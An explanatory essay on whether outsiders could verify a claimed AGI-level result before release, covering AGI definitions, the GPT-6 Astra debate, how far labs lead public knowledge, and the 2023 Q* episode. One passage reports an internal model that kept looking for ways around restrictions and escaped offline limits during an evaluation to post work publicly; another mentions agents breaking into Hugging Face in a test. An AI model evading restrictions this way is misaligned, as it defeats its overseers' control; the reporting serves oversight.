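# Could outsiders verify a claimed AGI-level research result before public release?

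## What exactly would have to be verified, and by whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They use new models internally before customers can, and until release the public has no direct way to find out what those models can do. During that time, a laboratory might announce that it has reached AGI, or a rumour might spread that it has. Whether outsiders could confirm this before release depends on exactly what the laboratory claims and what each outsider can see.

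Similar statements already circulate. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. In September, the Chinese trade outlet TMTPost had reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that OpenAI executives put the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. That report is secondhand, and it is unclear what 80% of AGI would mean. But an internal AGI system is the sort of thing outsiders would want to check and could not simply try out.

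### Four claims in one

"The laboratory has an AGI-level result" contains four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *Existence*: the laboratory really has the model.
2. *Correctness*: the result is right. The proof has no gap, or the program does what it should.
3. *Provenance*: the model produced the result in the way the laboratory describes, with the stated human help, data, computing power and number of attempts.
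4. *Generality*: the ability behind the result extends across most cognitive work and not just one field.

Suppose a laboratory announces that an unreleased model has proved Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The laboratory publishes the proof along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and the proof passes. An auditor then reads the logs and watches the model find the proof again from scratch, without a mathematician's help. The result's existence, correctness and provenance are now about as well established as they can be. The auditor then gives the model a year of invoices from a small bakery and asks why the business is losing money, and the model's answer is nonsense. The laboratory had trained it almost entirely on formal proofs, where a computer can mark every attempt automatically,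 and so had built a remarkable theorem prover but not an AGI.

A proof can also be correct while the claim about its provenance is false, for example if a staff mathematician supplied the key idea. A general system might produce a proof with a gap, as good human mathematicians sometimes do, so an error in the published result would not refute generality. Proving a famous theorem should still greatly raise anyone's estimate of the model's ability in mathematics. It should also raise their estimate of its ability in bookkeeping, but by a smaller amount that depends on how the laboratory trained it.

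A real case from November 2026 is similar. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, with help from a research version of Anthropic's model Claude. The communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, reportedly said that they had formally verified the proof. If so, there is strong evidence that it is correct. Its provenance remains unclear, because "with help from" could describe a model that tidied up a few lemmas or one that found the whole argument. Exame cautioned that the result is evidence about one piece of mathematics and not about the model's safety in other uses. The same caution applies to the model's generality.

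### What would count as general?

The best-known definition of AGI is in the Charter that sets out OpenAI's mission: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found its wording unchanged since at least March 2019. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the definition into breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do that work without a person directing every action.

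Both parts are harder to measure than they look. A verifier would have to decide whether "most" means most occupations, most hours or most wages, and whether physical work counts. They would also have to decide whether a system outperforms a bookkeeper only if it makes fewer errors, or also if it makes the same errors at a hundredth of the price. The same model could count as AGI or not, depending on these decisions.

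Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. In a January 2026 interview that Kantrowitz (2026) published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he defined AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", stressing the "all". The system would have to be able to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, a theory on the scale of general relativity, or a new genre of art, and it would also need physical intelligence. He said outright that it doesn't matter how many Erdős problems, the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a system solves. A month later, at a summit in New Delhi, he proposed an "Einstein Test", as Asia Business Daily reported in *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

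The imaginary Goldbach prover fails this definition even before the bakery is considered. Kantrowitz put the objection to Hassabis that a system able to do all this would count as superintelligence. Hassabis replied that individual people have done these things, so the standard is a human one. That is a fair answer about the concept, but it doesn't help a verifier much, because hardly any human would pass and a new theory of physics can take years to confirm.

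Other definitions of AGI would require different checks. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, lists one from 1997 that required systems to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. It also lists a 2023 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers replaced the single threshold with five levels, beginning with "Emerging" for systems on a par with unskilled people. Asking which level a system has reached is more useful to a verifier than asking whether it is AGI. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If that definition is right, an outsider can learn rather little from a finished result without knowing how much practice the model had.

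Others argue that verification is hopeless because no agreed test for AGI exists. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* compared deciding whether something is AGI to deciding whether a piece of art is a masterpiece. Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before his company launched its strongest model, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

The objection is right about the word "AGI", but it applies less to the specific claims behind it. If a laboratory specifies in advance the tasks, the people it will compare the model with and the pass mark, outsiders can check whether the model passed, even if they disagree about whether to call that AGI. Until the laboratory specifies these, it hasn't made a claim that anyone could verify.

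### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations, with plans to include paying customers over the following days. The launch did not settle whether the model is general, which suggests that access to a model is not enough to verify generality.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended his press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once given it legal force) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler,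 2026), which quotes these remarks from The New Stack, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal AGI claim. Outsiders therefore had very little to test, because only Brockman's personal belief was on the record.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. "AGI has arrived," he wrote in a post that The Tribune printed in *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 would come online next. TechRadar concluded that he had a commercial interest in the claim and recalled that he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless.

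ARC Prize had tested the model. Astra set a record on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that come without instructions, and the foundation called the result a step change. It still declined to call Astra AGI because the environments, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The foundation had said when it launched the test that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after seeing the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which is a weaker claim than saying Astra is not AGI.

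TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) made perhaps the most telling criticism, that the launch materials gave no score on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark for economically valuable work. OpenAI defines AGI by such work, so this is the score that bears most directly on its definition. There may be an ordinary reason for the omission, and TechRepublic accepted that it does not invalidate the other results.

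Some of the disagreement came from haste. TechRadar admitted that it had not yet tested Astra properly. But ARC Prize had run the model through its environments, and Brockman presumably had all the access he wanted, and they still reached different conclusions. Outsiders assessing an unreleased model would face the same trouble with the definition and have far less evidence.

### Who the outsiders are

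The public sees only what the laboratory chooses to publish. If that includes an artefact (an output, such as a proof, program or dataset, that people can examine without the model), anyone with the skill can check whether it is correct. The public has to take existence and provenance on trust.

Journalists can also interview sources. For its November report on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, the news site Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions, according to Exame. Such testimony has some value, but a reporter can rarely run the model to check it. Reporters also depend on the laboratory's figures. The Next Web later conceded that its launch coverage had compared Astra's best score with an older model's score from a different harness (the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a test), which made the improvement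 look bigger than it was.

Reviewers chosen by the laboratory get to use the model itself. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes praise from people at the software firm Cognition, the legal AI company Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street. Their praise may well be sincere, but the laboratory decided who got access and which sentences to print. OpenAI also quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, but the foundation's refusal to call the model AGI appears on ARC Prize's own site.

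Contracted evaluators, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, bring their own tests and judgement. They are the outsiders best placed to assess generality before release, within the limits of their agreements. But even hands-on testing doesn't reveal everything. In Astra's highest-scoring runs, for example, the model carried an internal reasoning state from one request to the next, and ARC Prize could not see its contents.

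Governments could in principle demand more than any private body, but in September 2026 they mostly did not. Pre-release review was voluntary in the United States and did not exist in Europe, as Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

Rival laboratories see no more of the model than the public does, barring leaks. But they know what their own unreleased models can do, and they can use that to judge whether another lab's claim is plausible. If Google DeepMind's internal systems were close to proving some theorem, Hassabis would have reason to believe OpenAI when it announced the proof, though he might not say so. When Kantrowitz told him that Altman wished everyone could agree that AGI had already gone by, Hassabis answered that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". He may be right, but as the head of a competing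 lab he also has an interest in doubting OpenAI's claims.

### Releasing a result without the model

A laboratory can publish a result without releasing the model that produced it, as OpenAI did with mathematics between May and December 2026. Publishing a proof is a much easier decision than releasing a model that can find such proofs, because a proof about prime numbers won't help anyone break into a computer and the model might.

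When OpenAI released Astra, it also published two results on gaps between primes. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The best known figure had been 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently brought it down to 240. OpenAI supplied the proofs, verification materials and an abridged version of the model's reasoning. A number theorist can check the figure of 186 without an OpenAI account, and could have done so even if the company had never released Astra. The abridged reasoning is some evidence that the model produced the proofs, but it is limited because OpenAI chose what to leave out.

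Releasing a model lets outsiders choose their own tasks, which a test of generality requires, but they may not get the same system the laboratory has. The version of Astra that went on sale refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, while testers working with OpenAI had run the model without its production safeguards and watched it break into well-defended browsers. Some models may never go on sale at all. Exame reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios this about part of their next generation. For those models, outsiders would have only the published results and the word of whoever had been given access.

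## How far ahead of public knowledge are the laboratories?

Laboratories are always ahead of the public because they build models before releasing them. How far ahead depends on whether the public is waiting to hear about a model or to use it. People may hear about a model within days of its first use and then wait months to try it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a mathematical proof from a new model that it had been training for only eleven days. At the start of December, Altman was still describing the company's next class of models as forthcoming.

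### From training run to general release

In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Outsiders normally learn nothing about a model during these stages unless somebody leaks. In March 2026, The Information reported on a memo in which Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model*, he expected to have the model within "a few weeks", and OpenAI planned to shut down its video app, Sora, partly to free computing capacity for it. The leak showed that OpenAI was serious about Spud but didn't reveal what the model could do.

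Laboratories occasionally disclose a training run. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted a large RL run on 28 August, after holding back such runs for future versions of Astra while it tightened security. A week later it announced that it had been training the new mathematics model since 28 August. The dates match, although OpenAI did not say that this was the same run. Even if it was, a careful reader of the first post would have known only that a large run was under way, and could not have guessed that a model would produce a proof about one of the most famous open problems in mathematics four days later.

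Staff often start using a model before its training has finished, and can keep using it internally for a long time without the public noticing. The September model is an extreme case. OpenAI said in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it put the model to work on 1 September, four days into the training described in the paper, and switched to a further-trained version partway through. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 5 September the model's agents arrived at a proof that they can, and OpenAI published it on 8 September.

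OpenAI was slower to describe the internal use of an earlier model. In May 2026 it announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 20 July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described what had happened when staff used the model. Previous models had given up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored access for some staff. The model had been back in use for several weeks when OpenAI published this account.

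Some of the model's work had already reached outsiders. During one internal evaluation, it got past the restrictions meant to keep it offline and posted an improvement to a public contest for training small language models quickly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants, who couldn't use the model themselves, had seen the improvement and built on it, and a string of later records credited it.

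Officials and outside evaluators may see a model before the public does. Altman demonstrated Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington before OpenAI had officially confirmed its name, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. When OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August, it also informed the administration, a White House official told Axios for *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The public usually reads the evaluators' findings at launch. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, on 17 November, the same day it released GPT-6.2.

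Laboratories can also release a model in steps, as OpenAI did with Astra. Most outsiders cannot ask the model their own questions until the last step is complete.

### How long the delays have been

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's safety documentation, and released it on 14 March 2023. For about seven months, the company had a much better model than any the public could use.

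OpenAI disclosed some news about Astra quickly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Critical is the top level on OpenAI's own risk scale. Astra's release began less than four weeks later.

| Model | Earlier date | Later date | Delay |
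|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022: end of training | 14 March 2023: release | about 7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026: official statement about internal tests | 3 September 2026: start of staged release | 27 days |
| Navier–Stokes model | 28 August 2026: training under way | 8 September 2026: first public mention | 11 days |
| Navier–Stokes model | 1 September 2026: first reported use | no confirmed release by 1 December 2026 | 91 days and counting |

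These delays are measured from different starting points. The figure for GPT-4 starts at the end of training, while the one for Astra starts after the public had already heard of it. An internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science before OpenAI confirmed the name, so the company's head start was longer than 27 days. The date of first internal use would be needed to calculate how much longer.

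It is unclear whether OpenAI has released the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. In early November, Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that the model was the next GPT and would arrive soon, according to the Chinese portal 凤凰网's *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. If Astra is the same model, it was released 77 days after its first reported use.

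GPT-6.2 Astra may not be the Navier–Stokes model, which OpenAI had called "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. By the company's own figures, as given in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. That is a good upgrade, but it looks smaller than the improvement OpenAI had described. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) also reported that on 1 December, two weeks after the launch, Altman was still talking about the next class of models in the future tense. More likely, the Navier–Stokes model was still unreleased then, or customers had received only a cheaper model related to it. Subscribers can't check, because they can't tell from a product name which training run a model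 came from.

### Turning a delay into capability

Estimating how much better the hidden model is from a delay in months requires a rate of progress. Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, roughly the pace that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each reported in mid-2026. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person, and a common convention counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. With a delay of *L* months, the laboratory's best model could complete tasks 2^(*L*/4) times as long as the best public model could. For six months, this factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the best public model could manage tasks of ten hours, the laboratory's best would manage tasks of 28 hours, or three and a half working days.

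Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the best score rises by 14 to 15 points a year, a model held back for six months would be about 7 points ahead of the best public model when it was finished. That would be a big lead compared with the gaps between competing laboratories. In November, the blogger thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's new model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had about the same score on the index.

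The calculation assumes that every model waits six months before release and that progress is steady, so the best internal model today is as good as the best public model will be in six months. The laboratories' lead is quite sensitive to the pace of progress. With a doubling time of seven months, the lead falls to a factor of 1.8, and with three months it rises to a factor of 4.

The formula also works in reverse, as a rough test of rumours. Suppose somebody claims that a laboratory's model can handle tasks a hundred times longer than the best public model can. At a doubling every four months, the laboratory would need a head start of almost 27 months. Nothing in the table is close to that, so the claim requires either a much longer period of secrecy or a sudden break in the trend, while a claim of tasks three times longer would require neither.

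But sudden breaks do seem to happen. When OpenAI published the ten results from Astra, its researcher Noam Brown wrote, "Sadly, no Millennium Prize Problems (yet)". Within weeks, OpenAI's next model solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. OpenAI also published a direct comparison of the two models on a selection of open mathematics problems. The internal model's best pass rate was close to 48%, almost three times Astra's best, as 第一财经's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) reported. Astra had started rolling out only five days before. An outsider who assumed that a new product was close to its maker's best would have been badly wrong, at least about mathematics.

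This chart is the closest thing to a published measurement of the gap, but it has serious limits. OpenAI selected the problems and ran the test. A tripled pass rate also doesn't mean the model is three times as capable. If many of the problems were only slightly too hard for Astra, a modest improvement would be enough to solve a lot of them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the model as more capable than Astra, but the quotation isn't independent evidence.

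The conversion can also overstate the gap. A model is usually less capable on its first day of internal use than at release, because the laboratory keeps training it in between. And a trend measured mostly on software tasks may be a poor guide to performance on other work, such as the bakery's invoices.

The laboratories also have more computing power than outsiders. On the order of 10,000 agents running at once settled Navier–Stokes, using about 130 billion output tokens (the units of text that models produce). At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1.3 million, so even after OpenAI releases the model, very few outsiders will be able to use it as OpenAI did. But OpenAI estimated that the tokens for all ten earlier results cost about $2,000 at the public rates for its Sol model, which a university department could afford.

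### Why the gap could grow

Researchers were worrying about internal deployment well before these cases. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticised safety policies that concentrate on testing a model just before release. Such tests make sense for cars and toys, METR argued, because those products mainly endanger customers. A capable AI model can do harm while still inside the company, through theft, misuse by staff or its own actions, so a test just before release may come too late.

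Three months later, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) called the governance of internal deployment a "critical blind spot". Apollo, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argued that companies will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* cites companies and independent experts who think that AI could match or surpass human intelligence by 2030. Apollo's main concern is that if a laboratory uses its best model to build a better one, and that one to build the next, progress could speed up without outsiders seeing it.

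This loop would widen the gap calculated earlier even if every model still reached the public after six months. If internal use cut the doubling time from four months to two, the same six-month delay would put the laboratory ahead by a factor of 8 instead of 2.8. An outsider who used the old trend would underestimate the laboratory's lead and could not notice the error until the next release.

The laboratories' own measures suggest that models are becoming useful for research, but they don't establish that the loop has started. Altman said at a developer conference on 29 September that OpenAI now had its AI research intern (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. Such a system saves researchers time but doesn't decide what to work on.

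OpenAI also tests models for what it calls AI self-improvement. In one test, the model has to diagnose failed OpenAI experiments from their code and logs. In another, it has to cut the time needed to train a small language model. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold in this category, though an unreleased model could have met it earlier. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework describes that level as roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Thezvi judged the tests too thin to give a great picture by themselves but good enough when combined with experience of using the model internally, which outsiders don't have.

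Security restrictions can make part of the gap permanent. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The version on general sale therefore refuses such work. Some of the Astra scores OpenAI published came from a configuration reserved for approved users, so ordinary customers could not reproduce them even though they were accurate. OpenAI planned to limit the most permissive version of GPT-6.2 to an even smaller group at launch.

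The same concerns can slow a laboratory's internal work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that stricter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. The pause gave the public time to catch up, but OpenAI also delayed a release that summer, which let it pull further ahead. It is hard to say which had the larger effect.

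Laboratories sometimes never release a model. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned for October. OpenAI's later comparisons fit this account, since it measured GPT-6.2 Sol against GPT-6.1 Sol but measured GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Astra, skipping GPT-6.1 Astra. The public may never get to try GPT-6.1 Astra, but it may well have received most of the same abilities a few weeks late, in GPT-6.2 Astra.

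Laboratories can hold back results as well as models. In November 2026, an interviewer on the podcast Cheeky Pint asked Altman whether OpenAI had unpublished discoveries, and he said yes without hesitating, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI multiplie les découvertes scientifiques, et certains chercheurs parlent d'une «bombe géante»*. In the same conversation, he argued that humanity deserves access to fundamental knowledge and that his company shouldn't keep a major discovery secret. The two statements are compatible if the unpublished work is waiting for someone to check it and write it up. A backlog is plausible, since OpenAI had just put out 722 manuscripts. But Altman's answer would be true whether the unpublished work was forty minor lemmas or a cure for a disease, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of what OpenAI has.

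Anthropic also uses models for research before the public can try them. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布用 AI 模型 88 小时攻克了千禧年大奖难题*, it announced in August that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and the model reportedly raised the figure to 67.2%. The reported proof of the full hypothesis, also with help from a research version of Claude, followed in November. If both reports are right, Anthropic was doing mathematics at this level with unreleased models for about three months.

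### Does competition keep the gap short?

Laboratories have good commercial reason to release strong models quickly. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, who can easily switch to a rival. When Altman wrote the Spud memo, OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic in AI systems for business, and a company in that position has little reason to hold back a strong model for six months. Rivalry can also lead to fast publication, as in the Navier–Stokes episode. OpenAI began that effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and it went from first attempt to publication in a week. It later traced the rumour to work by an Anthropic employee and a mathematician at New York University.

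OpenAI rushed out the proof but did not release the model. An announcement earns a laboratory most of the prestige with few of the drawbacks of a release. Releasing a model takes up computing power that the laboratory could use for research, and it lets rivals train their own models on its answers (distillation). OpenAI strengthened its defences against distillation in GPT-6.2.

Close competition between public models isn't good evidence that the laboratories are only slightly ahead of public knowledge. If OpenAI and Anthropic each held back every model for six months, their public models would still be closely matched, and customers would see the same competition six months later.

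Competition probably keeps the delay before release short for an ordinary commercial model, whose value lies mostly in what customers will pay for it. It does so less reliably for a model that is very good at AI research, because the laboratory may gain more by using that model to build the next one than by selling it. Such a model is also the kind most likely to lead a laboratory to claim AGI.

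## What do leaks, staff warnings and board decisions prove?

A laboratory can't hide a model from its own staff, so outsiders may realise that something is going on long before they have anything to examine. A researcher might talk to a reporter or resign in protest, or the board might dismiss the chief executive without a clear explanation. Outsiders then have to guess what is happening. OpenAI's Q* project, which became public in November 2023, is a good test of such guesses because court testimony and later products have since shown which of the original reports were right.

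### The Q* reports

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it (Fortune, 2023). The directors gave no examples. More than 700 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and by late Tuesday Altman had his job back.

On Wednesday, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) offered another explanation for the dismissal. Two unnamed people said that several researchers had written to the board beforehand, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of the two said that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* (pronounced Q-star) might be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. With vast computing resources, Q* could reportedly solve certain mathematical problems. Its results were only at grade-school level,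 but they made researchers very optimistic about what would come next. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* added that Q* had not seen these problems in training, which helps explain the optimism.

Reuters said that it had not seen the letter, that the researchers who supposedly wrote it did not reply to its reporters, and that it could not check what Q* could do. The two sources did not specify which dangers the letter described. They also called the letter one item on a longer list of grievances, so even by their account the board might have dismissed Altman without it.

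Coverage did not always keep these caveats. The story's web address contains the words "precipitated by letter", while the headline on Reuters' copy in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, describes the warning only as coming "ahead of" the dismissal. Reuters had probably softened an earlier headline. The next morning, Hetzner (2023) wrote in Fortune that a potential breakthrough may have contributed to Altman's removal. That was a fair summary, but the two articles together still relied on only two people's accounts.

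But a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. A week later, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger the same about the letter and said it was unclear whether anyone had written one.

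*About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'*, a blog post from the time, compared Reuters's two sources with The Verge's one. The comparison doesn't settle much, because the sources may have known about different things. If the letter was drafted but never sent, a researcher could truthfully say that colleagues had drafted it, and a director could truthfully say that no letter had arrived.

One of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had acknowledged both Q* and the letter in a message to staff from Mira Murati, its chief technology officer. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Murati had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. The message itself could have decided the matter, but outsiders could not read it and had only these two descriptions.

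At the end of November 2023, outsiders could be confident that the project existed. The Information had reported on it separately, and two people familiar with it had described it to The Atlantic. When The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak", which suggests that the leak was real. The letter and its part in the dismissal were in dispute. The idea that Q* was AGI, or nearly so, was conjecture. Even the staff who were excited about it were predicting what a program that could do school mathematics would grow into, and The Atlantic's two sources doubted that it justified their colleagues' dread.

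People soon connected the conjecture to older rumours. In September, an anonymous account called Jimmy Apples had posted that "AGI has been achieved internally". Altman repeated the phrase on Reddit, then edited his comment to say he was joking and that nobody would announce AGI that way. On 16 November, the day before his dismissal, he told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance". The Decoder suggested that the Jimmy Apples post and the summit remark might both refer to Q*. They might, but Altman could have said the same about almost any good result, and Jimmy Apples never specified what had been achieved, so both statements were easy to connect to Q* afterwards.

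### What came out later

When Reuters published the dramatic version, there was already good evidence against it. Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, wrote on 20 November that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

The directors' accounts agree with him. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said that he had withheld information from the board for years and given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She and another former director, Tasha McCauley, repeated the main point under oath at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the process started when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, came to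 her with concerns. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* summarises the former directors' reason for dismissing Altman as a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

Sutskever's testimony is the most telling because he reportedly led the work behind Q* and also sat on the board, so the directors probably didn't need a letter to learn about the project. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had thought about Altman's removal for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he had compiled a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. A leading researcher had therefore sent the directors an alarming document shortly before the dismissal, but it was about Altman, not Q*. Reuters' sources may have heard a garbled account of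 this memo, but nobody has shown that, and the letter they described came from several researchers.

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. This would be weak evidence by itself, since the new board commissioned the review and OpenAI published only a summary. It is much stronger because Toner and McCauley, who had lost their board seats and had no reason to protect the company, also described a loss of trust. They disagree with OpenAI about whether the dismissal was justified, but neither side attributes it to a discovery.

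Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, the two researchers who reportedly built Q*, left OpenAI shortly after the board dismissed Altman and returned when he did. If the board had acted to stop a discovery that frightened them, they would probably have sided with the board. Their loyalty to Altman, like the other evidence, suggests that this was not why the board acted, but it isn't conclusive because employees also had money and friendships at stake.

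The technical part of the leak has held up better. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning in a project called Strawberry, formerly called Q*. In September OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1, with one attempt per problem, solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad team, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

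If Q* led to o1, as reported, the sources had noticed an important advance about ten months before the public could try it. It wasn't AGI, and o1 did not endanger humanity. But the researchers who got excited about school mathematics had good reason to be, given that less than three years later an OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. An outsider in November 2023 would have done best to expect rapid progress in mathematics and ignore the rest of the story.

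### What a board can know and do

In 2023, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's whole business and, according to the company's published description of its structure, was responsible for determining when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence did not cover technology beyond that point, so the decision could have been worth billions of dollars. If the directors had believed that Q* was AGI, they could have formally declared it. They did not, which is some evidence that they didn't believe it was AGI.

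A board may have every legal right to information and still know very little. Toner said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Directors work part-time and mostly hear what executives choose to tell them. Sutskever's memo also relied on secondhand information. He testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati and that he hadn't checked her accounts with the other people involved. He said he had since learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". Outsiders who infer a model's abilities from a board's decision are relying on the directors' understanding of what an executive told them about the researchers' findings.

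If a laboratory's board dismisses its chief executive with a one-sentence explanation, outsiders may not be able to tell why. He could have concealed a breakthrough, skipped a safety test on an ordinary model, or lied to the directors about an investment, and the press release would be the same in each case. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need evidence that is likely in one and unlikely in the others. For a breakthrough, that might be a sudden tightening of security around one project, computing power moved away from products, or urgent briefings for officials. There was no public sign of any of these in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

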